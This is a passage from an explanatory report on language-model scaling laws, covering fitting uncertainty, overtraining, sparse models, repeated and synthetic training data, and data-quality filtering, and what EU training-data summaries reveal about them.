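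Better fitting can't remove all of this uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. For the Chinchilla data, 300 times the largest run is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

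The formula may also have the wrong shape. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that bigger models gain more from extra text. They propose

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. In their own runs k came out at about 0.31, and in a public set called Farseer at 0.41. They fitted both formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict the largest ones. On their own runs the Chinchilla law missed by 5.2% on average and the new formula by 0.7%. An error of 5.2% on a loss of 2 is about 0.10 nats, more than the entire range of the EU's largest band.

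The case for the new formula is weaker elsewhere. On the largest Farseer runs, it cut the average error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla data the two formulas did about equally well. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in how developers tune their training partly explain this. No run in either set exceeded 512 billion tokens, so the new formula's predictions at 10 trillion are also extrapolations.

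Even so, the broad result holds on different data. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to Videau and colleagues' own runs, gives a data term of about 1.15 at 1 billion tokens and 0.07 at 10 trillion. A forecaster can reasonably rely on that drop, but shouldn't use differences in the second decimal place to rank two frontier models.

### Why developers train past the optimum

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer also has to pay to run the model afterwards. Each token a user sends or receives takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run for as long as it is in service. It can therefore be worth using extra compute in training to make a smaller model as good as a larger one, a practice researchers call overtraining.

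*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) works out the trade-off by finding the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that reach a given loss with the least total compute for training and use, 6ND + 2N × (tokens in use). If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens with it, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would save 17% of the total compute. With heavier use, the model that needs the least total compute is smaller still.

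Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 7B and 8 trillion for Gemma 2 9B, or about 290 and 890 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 8B, or about 1,875 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling* adds another reason for the practice. If a model will attempt each problem many times, a small model can make more attempts with the same compute.

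Extra text keeps helping at these ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, taking the smallest (150 million parameters) to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss never levelled off. But it fell more slowly than a Chinchilla-style fit to ordinary runs would suggest. The formula gives a data term of roughly 0.5 at 10 trillion tokens when it is fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Including the longer runs lowers that term to about 0.11. A forecaster who applies constants from lightly trained models to a heavily overtrained one is therefore likely to expect too much from extra tokens.

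### Why a token count needs a parameter count

A model's size and training compute cannot be reliably estimated from its token count alone, because some developers overtrain their models, using more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the rule of 20 recommends. Dividing Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens by 20 gives 750 billion parameters, about 94 times the actual number.

The table uses 6ND to estimate training compute and the original Chinchilla constants to predict loss for five models. The losses are predictions rather than measurements, and they assume that the models differ only in size and amount of training data.

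| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
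| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 0.244 | 0.091 | 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.104 | 0.084 | 1.88 |

Llama 3 8B was trained on more than ten times as many tokens as Chinchilla, but the law predicts a slightly higher loss for it because it is much smaller. With the refitted constants, the gap in Chinchilla's favour grows to 0.05 nats. Ranking the two by token count would therefore reverse the predicted order.

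DeepSeek-V3 was trained on only about a third more tokens than SmolLM3-3B, but with 16 times as much compute. The scaling law predicts that DeepSeek-V3's loss is 0.15 nats lower. The extra tokens account for only 0.007 nats of that difference, and the model's larger size accounts for the rest. The EU's summary doesn't require developers to report model size, and closed developers usually keep it secret.

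A forecaster also cannot safely infer a large frontier model's size from its token count by assuming that the model is compute-optimal. Videau and colleagues extrapolated two formulas fitted to the Farseer data to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The optimum was about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and 20 to 40 under their own. Even if the developer did train a compute-optimal model and the token count is known, the two formulas give model sizes that differ tenfold.

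### Which parameters count in a sparse model

DeepSeek-V3 raises another difficulty because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters or as active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. A model is sparse if its active share is small and dense if it uses all its parameters for every token.

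Compute depends on the active parameters, so 6ND still works if N is the active count. Loss depends on both the active and total counts. The experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) include a dense model with 1.0 billion parameters and a sparse one with 8.5 billion, of which 1.0 billion are active. Both were trained on 20 billion tokens, so 6ND is the same for both. But the size term in the original Chinchilla law is 0.35 if N is the active count and 0.17 if it is the total. The difference is nearly twice the range of the EU's largest band.

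Neither count is right by itself. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports widely varying losses among models with similar total parameters, and its fit improves greatly once it includes how sparse each model is. Researchers have therefore extended the law. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), it becomes

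L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

where N is now the total parameter count and S measures sparsity. The data term keeps its old form, and sparsity enters through the last two terms. The formula predicted the losses of larger models that the researchers had held back from the fit to within half a percent.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* finds that more sparsity lowers the best achievable loss at every compute budget, while *Towards Principled Design* finds that less sparsity gives better results. The findings probably differ because the papers hold different things constant. A sparser model can have more total parameters for the same compute, but if the total is fixed, it uses fewer of them on each token.

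Sparsity can save a lot of compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 models, used its own scaling law to design a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters that was over seven times as compute-efficient as a comparable dense one. The design also required choosing the number and size of the experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) needs five factors to predict loss, and covers only models with up to 9 billion total parameters and 100 billion tokens. An outsider who knows only one of the five, the amount of data, can predict little with such a formula.

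### Why losses from different developers don't line up

Even a forecaster who knew N, D and the sparsity would have trouble checking a predicted loss against a published one, because loss is an average per token and developers' tokens differ in length. Suppose one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes (about four English letters) and another's average five. A loss of 2.0 with the first is equivalent to 2.5 with the second, because each longer token contains more text to predict.

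Researchers correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and converting it to bits. Both models in the example then score 0.72 bits per byte. But the scores still aren't comparable if the models were tested on different text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.67 on web pages and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's published loss curve has the same problem because the company measures it on its own code.

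Dataset size can also distort the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have trained on more of the test passages than Gopher because it trained on four times as much text, in which case a lower loss would partly reflect memorization.

The constants depend on the text and on the developer's methods. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to two sets of runs and got an E of 0.45 for the Farseer runs and 1.75 for their own. That gap of 1.3 nats is larger than the range of the EU's middle band. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for the same result. Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, a gain that token counts would not show.

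Developers can avoid these problems by forecasting their own models. Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that Marin, a project that trains language models in public, announced a predicted loss of 2.252 for a sparse model before training it, and that the finished model had a slightly lower loss. The model has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and its training budget of 10²³ FLOP implies about a trillion tokens. Putting those figures into the Chinchilla law gives a loss between 1.94 and 2.04, depending on the constants and the parameter count used. That is at least 0.2 nats below Marin's forecast, even though the model's size, data and compute are all known.

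## Repeated and synthetic data: when a larger count means less new information

Developers often train a model on the same text several times and add text generated by other models. Either practice can add trillions of tokens to the count without adding any new human writing. The Chinchilla scaling law doesn't account for this, so a forecaster has to estimate the effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would have the same training value, before applying it.

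### What a second pass is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for one to 1,500 passes over samples of web text. In one set of runs, they kept model size and compute fixed and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also held up until about four passes, then began to drop.

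Their formula assumes that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and D′ is the effective data. The constant R* controls how fast repeats lose value and is about 15.4 in a fit to 182 training runs. When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeats are almost as good as fresh text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U(1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the unique tokens.

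The table applies the formula to 10 trillion unique tokens. The last column gives the data term of the Chinchilla law, in nats, using the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for the kind of web text they used.

| Passes | Tokens seen | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | no repeats | 0.039 |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37.3 trillion | 0.91 | 0.024 |
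| 16 | 160 trillion | 105.8 trillion | 0.64 | 0.017 |
| no limit | no limit | 163.9 trillion | 0 | 0.014 |

The fourth pass adds 8.5 trillion tokens of effective data and the sixteenth adds 3.9 trillion, although each takes as much compute as the first. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the formula, in which no run exceeded 900 billion tokens. An EU summary would show the same size band for every row, because providers measure their data before training starts.

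A count of tokens seen has the opposite problem. If a developer reports 40 trillion, the model may have been trained on 40 trillion unique tokens once, 10 trillion four times or 2.5 trillion sixteen times. In the last case, the effective data is only 26.5 trillion tokens, so a model trained once on 30 trillion unique tokens would have more effective data despite its smaller count.

### When repetition does harm

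In this formula, extra passes can never make a model worse. Real models do get worse if they overfit, meaning they memorise the training text and lose accuracy on anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this and left out most of those runs when fitting the formula, reasoning that a developer would stop training.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* puts the damage into the law as a separate penalty. In its simplest version,

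L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still shrink the data term as if they were fresh, but each repeat adds a cost, which is greater for a large model with little unique text. The researchers tested a fuller version of the law by letting it compete with the 2023 formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to spend, the 2023 formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When the researchers trained both, the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3.

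Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoid choosing a formula in advance. For each model size they trained a series of models on fresh text alone, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. On average, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones was about

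2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D/N is the number of tokens seen per parameter. That is four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes for every model. If Chai and Xiong's result holds at larger scales, the small, overtrained models that developers now favour can stand more repetition than a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio. But the models behind this formula had at most 361 million parameters.

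A forecaster who knew the number of unique tokens and the number of passes could still be badly wrong, because the order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong compared runs with identical counts and found that replaying one chunk of the dataset several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. For four-byte tokens, that is about 1.3 nats per token, more than the range of the EU's middle band. No competent developer would train a frontier model that way, but outsiders would not be able to see smaller differences of the same kind either.

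### Training methods that get more from repeats

Since 2025 several groups have found ways to keep repeated text useful for longer. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings the models overfitted, and making them bigger didn't help much. The researchers then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined, even with unlimited compute.

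Averaging many models would take a lot of computing power in daily use, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's benefit. In a test on mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws* finds that a simpler change, strong weight decay, cuts its overfitting penalty by about 70% on its own. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) recommends two others, using smaller batches (the groups of examples a model processes between updates) and joining documents into new sequences on every pass.

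A more radical option is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides instead of predicting text from left to right. The hidden tokens change with each pass, so repeating a document gives the model a different task. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. They estimated R* at about 500 for the diffusion models, compared with 15 for the ordinary ones. With the diffusion value, sixteen passes over 10 trillion tokens would be worth 158 trillion fresh tokens instead of 106 trillion.

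Earlier studies that used each token only once found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones to reach the same loss. Diffusion models are more useful when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding benchmarks.

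Abandoning ordinary models may not be necessary, though. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced most of the gain to randomly hiding tokens and looked for a substitute that needs less compute. They trained small models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Averaged across six benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with dropout, an old technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, scored 51.3%.

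The constant of 15.4 therefore describes one way of training, and a developer can change it with a setting it doesn't disclose publicly. A forecaster who applied the 2023 formula to a lab with better methods would underestimate the value of that lab's repeated data. But most of this evidence comes from very small datasets, and it doesn't show what happens when a frontier developer repeats trillions of tokens.

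In post-training, repeating data can even work better than adding fresh data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples gave better reasoning scores than one pass over a larger set.

### Three ways for a model to write training data

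The simplest kind of synthetic data is a rewrite, which a developer makes by asking a model to restate a web page in another form. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used four formats: a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table and a tutorial. A rewrite is close to a repeat with different wording, because most of its facts are already in the original.

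The rewriting model may also add things that it learned elsewhere. To see whether rewrites help without this outside knowledge, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of web text. They used 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions, then had it rewrite the whole collection. Next, they trained new models of the same size as the rewriter on a mixture of originals and rewrites. These models reached a lower loss than the best models trained on the originals alone, at every size tested, up to three billion parameters. Evidently, a model can learn more from a text when it also trains on reworded versions than when it only trains on the original repeatedly.

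A developer can also ask a model to write entirely new material, such as textbook chapters on chosen topics or mathematics problems with solutions. Some of this material can be checked automatically. For example, the developer can run tests on generated programs and discard those that fail. The remaining examples are more reliable than the model's unfiltered output.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. The seven-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Adding 800,000 examples to a pretraining set of many trillions of tokens would barely change the total.

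These methods overlap, because any text from a stronger model passes on some of what that model knows.

### Does training on model output ruin a model?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning about synthetic data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process for several generations. Quality fell with each generation until the last models produced nonsense, a decline they call model collapse. Rare words and facts disappear first, because a finite sample of a model's output will miss some of them and the next model never sees them. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

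Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the result depends on discarding the old data. They proved for linear regression, a simple statistical model, that the error grows steadily if each synthetic dataset replaces the one before, but stays below a fixed limit if each is added to the existing data. They found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories.

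The second set-up is closer to what developers do, since they keep their web text and add to it. The error stops growing in that set-up, but this doesn't show that synthetic text helps. However, some theoretical work suggests that even 1% of synthetic data can do lasting harm.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this on more realistic models. They trained over 1,000 models, with up to three billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. Models trained on rewritten web pages showed no sign of collapse. Training on newly generated textbooks alone gave a noticeably higher loss, much as the pessimists predicted. But a mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text beat web text alone once the dataset was larger than about 20 billion tokens.

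These experiments cover only one round of synthetic data. Frontier developers have already used more than one, since GPT-5.4 generated data for GPT-5.5, and both generated data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's abilities make a general collapse implausible, but they don't rule out a gradual loss of rare knowledge that the usual benchmarks would miss.

### How much synthetic text is best?

Kang and colleagues found that a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with five to ten times less training, at least on their larger datasets. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise reports that mixtures beat purely synthetic text for every prompt tested.

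Kang and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewrites in polished prose is about 30%, whatever the size of the model or dataset. Other experiments suggest that the best share varies. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports about 12.5% for a three-billion-parameter model and 25% for one twice that size.

Roberts and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the compute needed for rewriting. Reading and rewriting a token takes about four operations for each of the rewriter's parameters, and training on the result takes six for each of the new model's. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, producing a rewrite therefore takes more compute than training a one-billion-parameter model on it, but adds only about 5% to the compute for training a 22-billion-parameter model. In their experiments, the best share of rewritten data for general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP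 to 32% at 10²² FLOP. For code and mathematics it reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had been trained on better code and mathematics than the web text contained.

The best share of synthetic data also rises when natural text is scarce. When Roberts and colleagues limited a three-billion-parameter model to 5 billion tokens of original text, the best share was 13% on a budget of three passes and 71% on a budget of 24. A frontier lab that is running short of good text might therefore use far more than 30% synthetic data, and people outside the lab couldn't tell.

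It would be convenient to give synthetic tokens an exchange rate, as the 2023 formula does for repeats, but the law that Roberts and colleagues fitted shows why this may not work. For a model that reads each original document only once, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(r)

where r is the share of rewrites. The share changes E, the loss that remains with unlimited data, so a good mixture can reach a loss that no amount of the original text would give. In their largest experiment, with the same model size and number of tokens, 32% rewrites lowered the average loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. That is about 0.2 nats for a four-byte token, twice the range of the EU's largest band. A third of the improvement came from one source, a collection of computer code, which was scarce in the original text. For a model already trained on plenty of code, the gain would probably be smaller.

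### High scores from a small corpus

Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of synthetic data making up for a smaller dataset. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) introduced the first, phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that learned to write Python from about 7 billion tokens. Of these, 6 billion were selected from the web and 1 billion were written by GPT-3.5 in the style of textbooks and exercises. After roughly eight passes over the data, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval. StarCoder, an open model twelve times its size, had trained on a trillion tokens and solved 33.6%, so ranking the two by amount of data would have put them in the wrong order.

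Critics suspected that the Phi models had learned the style of the tests. Synthetic exercises can closely resemble benchmark questions without copying any of them, so the usual searches for leaked questions may miss the problem. To check this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and gave both sets to many models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). The Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-3 still solved most of the new problems, so it had real ability, though GSM8K overstated it.

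Microsoft tested Phi-4 on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting the model's training data. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o, which had generated much of Phi-4's synthetic data. This is good evidence that Phi-4's skill in mathematics carries over to new questions. The result is less informative about factual knowledge, where Microsoft reports that Phi-4 is weak and prone to making things up. A forecaster should expect a small model trained on synthetic data to do better on reasoning benchmarks than its size suggests, and should discount scores on older tests.

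Phi-4 also shows how much a single count can conceal. Microsoft's technical report breaks down the roughly 10 trillion tokens that the model saw in pretraining:

| Source | Share of tokens seen | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
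| Acquired sources, such as books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The model was trained on about three times as many tokens as the corpus contains, and more than half of those training tokens were synthetic. Microsoft chose to repeat a small amount of synthetic text almost fourteen times rather than add more fresh web pages. A forecaster would need these details to estimate effective data, but the EU form doesn't cover any of them.

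### What the public summaries leave out

A provider that answers yes to the form's question about synthetic data must also state which kinds of content the data covers and which models produced it. As with other sources, the form has no question about the amount. It also has none about whether the text was rewritten or new, whether the provider used it in pretraining or post-training, or how many passes the model made.

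OpenAI reports using synthetic text, images, audio and video to train GPT-6 Astra. It generated this data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as specialised internal models and third-party models that it does not name. The synthetic data was used to fill gaps where training data is scarce and to provide examples of skills such as reasoning and coding. This suggests targeted exercises more than bulk rewriting of the web, but the filing does not give synthetic text's share of the total, which could be 2% or 60%.

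Anthropic discloses less about Claude Opus 5. The form asks for the names of the models that generated synthetic data, but the company lists only types: speech-to-text models, language models and models that handle both images and text. It adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Because speech-to-text output counts as synthetic, the category includes lecture transcripts, which give a language model human knowledge that may not exist in writing anywhere else. It also includes the fifth rewrite of a Wikipedia article, which adds almost nothing.

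Synthetic data can move a model into a higher size band. A provider with 6 trillion tokens of human writing belongs in the middle band. If it rewrites most of that text once and adds the result, its total passes 10 trillion and it reports the same band as a rival with 40 trillion tokens of original text.

### Is the generator's name a better clue than the count?

The generators' names at least distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.5, which the size bands don't. A model trained on a strong model's outputs gets better solutions and explanations, and DeepSeek's small models show that even a small number of these can improve a model substantially.

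For rewriting, though, a stronger generator doesn't reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were better than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but the 70-billion-parameter model's were no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and for polished prose they were worse. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier study, at the scale of trillions of tokens, in which the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off at about three billion parameters. In that study, the rewriter's benchmark scores also poorly predicted the value of its text.

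A student model can also outperform the teacher model that generated its synthetic training data. Roberts and colleagues' largest model predicted text better than the model that rewrote its training data on 10 of 16 test sources, with about a tenth of that model's training compute. Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, in the mathematics competitions. A forecaster therefore can't treat the teacher's score as an upper limit on the student's. It isn't a safe lower limit either, because a small student may copy a teacher's style without matching its ability.

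For frontier models, the name of the model that generated the synthetic data also adds little to what a forecaster already knows. A leading lab nearly always uses its own recent models, so anyone who had followed OpenAI's releases could have guessed the list for GPT-6 Astra. The name is more useful when a small developer with little compute reports that another company's frontier model wrote its data. A forecast based only on the small developer's token count and training compute would then underestimate what its model can do, especially in mathematics and coding, and the generator's name may be the only public sign of this.

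## Data quality: why equal quantities give unequal models

Human-written tokens also differ in value, even when a model sees each one only once. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares two seven-billion-parameter models, each trained on 280 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, scored 37.3% on MMLU. The model trained on the researchers' own collection scored 50.8%. Both collections came from the same web archive, so the difference came from how their makers selected and cleaned the pages.

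### From web pages to a training set

That archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation's copy of billions of web pages. Li and colleagues took everything in it from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens, and trained models after each cleaning step to see whether the step helped. Their main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

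The first step is extraction, in which software separates the main text of a page from its menus, adverts and code. The plain-text versions that Common Crawl supplies still contain a lot of clutter. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on those versions, and 24.1 or 24.5 when trained on text from two stricter extraction tools.

Simple rules then remove spam, pages full of repeated phrases and pages in unwanted languages. Keeping only English leaves about 28% of the tokens in Common Crawl, and the full set of rules behind the public dataset RefinedWeb leaves 13%. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on RefinedWeb still did better in tests than those trained on three other public datasets, although two of those also included sources such as Wikipedia.

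Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text. This reduces the quantity of data without losing much information, and less of the training goes to memorising passages that appear on thousands of pages.

Li and colleagues found that the key step was filtering with a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page. They trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, made up of answers written for training chatbots and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and half were random web pages. A seven-billion-parameter model had a CORE score of 41.0 when they kept only the top 10% of pages, and 38.7 when they kept the top 20%. The choice of good examples mattered even more, since using Wikipedia for them gave a score of only 35.7. Human ratings of the pages were not much help in choosing a filter.

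The finished dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original 240 trillion. On the EU form, a provider would tick the middle text band if it trained on this dataset and the largest if it trained on the raw archive.

Models improved because each one trained on a fixed number of tokens, so every poor page that the researchers removed made room for a better one. But strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer that filters too hard runs out and has to repeat text or add synthetic data. *FLUX* (2026), which compares several ways of cleaning web text, describes the trade-off between keeping tokens and raising quality as the main difficulty with rule-based filters.

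After cleaning the web text, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from question sites. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it came from their own filtered set. The best mixture therefore depends on how good the web text already is. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the developers of this family of Arabic and English models ran 56 trials to narrow down their mixture. They settled on 40% general web text, 28% Arabic, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic data.

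Many developers also save their best text for the end of training, when the training software makes smaller adjustments to the parameters. Li and colleagues used more strictly filtered web pages and extra mathematics for the last 200 to 270 billion tokens of their largest run, a choice that a token count doesn't reflect. Saving the best text for last doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a trial on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the final-stage mixture that the *Jais 2* team chose raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points in Arabic and 0.2 in English, and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 3.4% to 2.4%.

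### Data against model design, 2019 to 2025

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment on how much recent progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

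Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of the two, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every run used the same tokenizer. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the best one.

The study compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because ranking them by their loss on one fixed text would have favoured those trained on the most similar data. It calculated compute-efficiency gains by taking the score that an older dataset or recipe reached with a given amount of compute and finding the least compute with which a newer one reached the same score. If this takes 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old dataset and 10¹⁸ with the new one, the gain is tenfold.

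At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changing the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Per year, that is a factor of 1.51 for data (1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24 for the model recipe (1.19 to 1.29), with ranges of one standard deviation either side. Over six years, those ranges correspond to gains of roughly 9- to 15-fold for data and 3- to 5-fold for the model recipe.

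Patel and Han concluded that the gains from recipes and from datasets are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, changing both together gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would wrongly give about 44.

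The measurements are noisy. Patel and Han trained each model used for the compute curves at least three times, but each of the 49 combinations only once. The 2022 recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, though it did better at all the smaller ones. Patel and Han also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, only to a limited extent. They believe the true uncertainty for model recipes is larger than their error ranges indicate.

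The choice of benchmarks affects the result too. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, so a programming test might have reversed that order.

A bigger doubt is whether the result holds at the frontier. The largest budget in the experiment was about 1/330,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Many improvements in model design, such as mixture-of-experts and methods that keep long training runs stable, help large models most, so a small experiment understates their benefit. Small models may also benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. Patel and Han raise both objections themselves.

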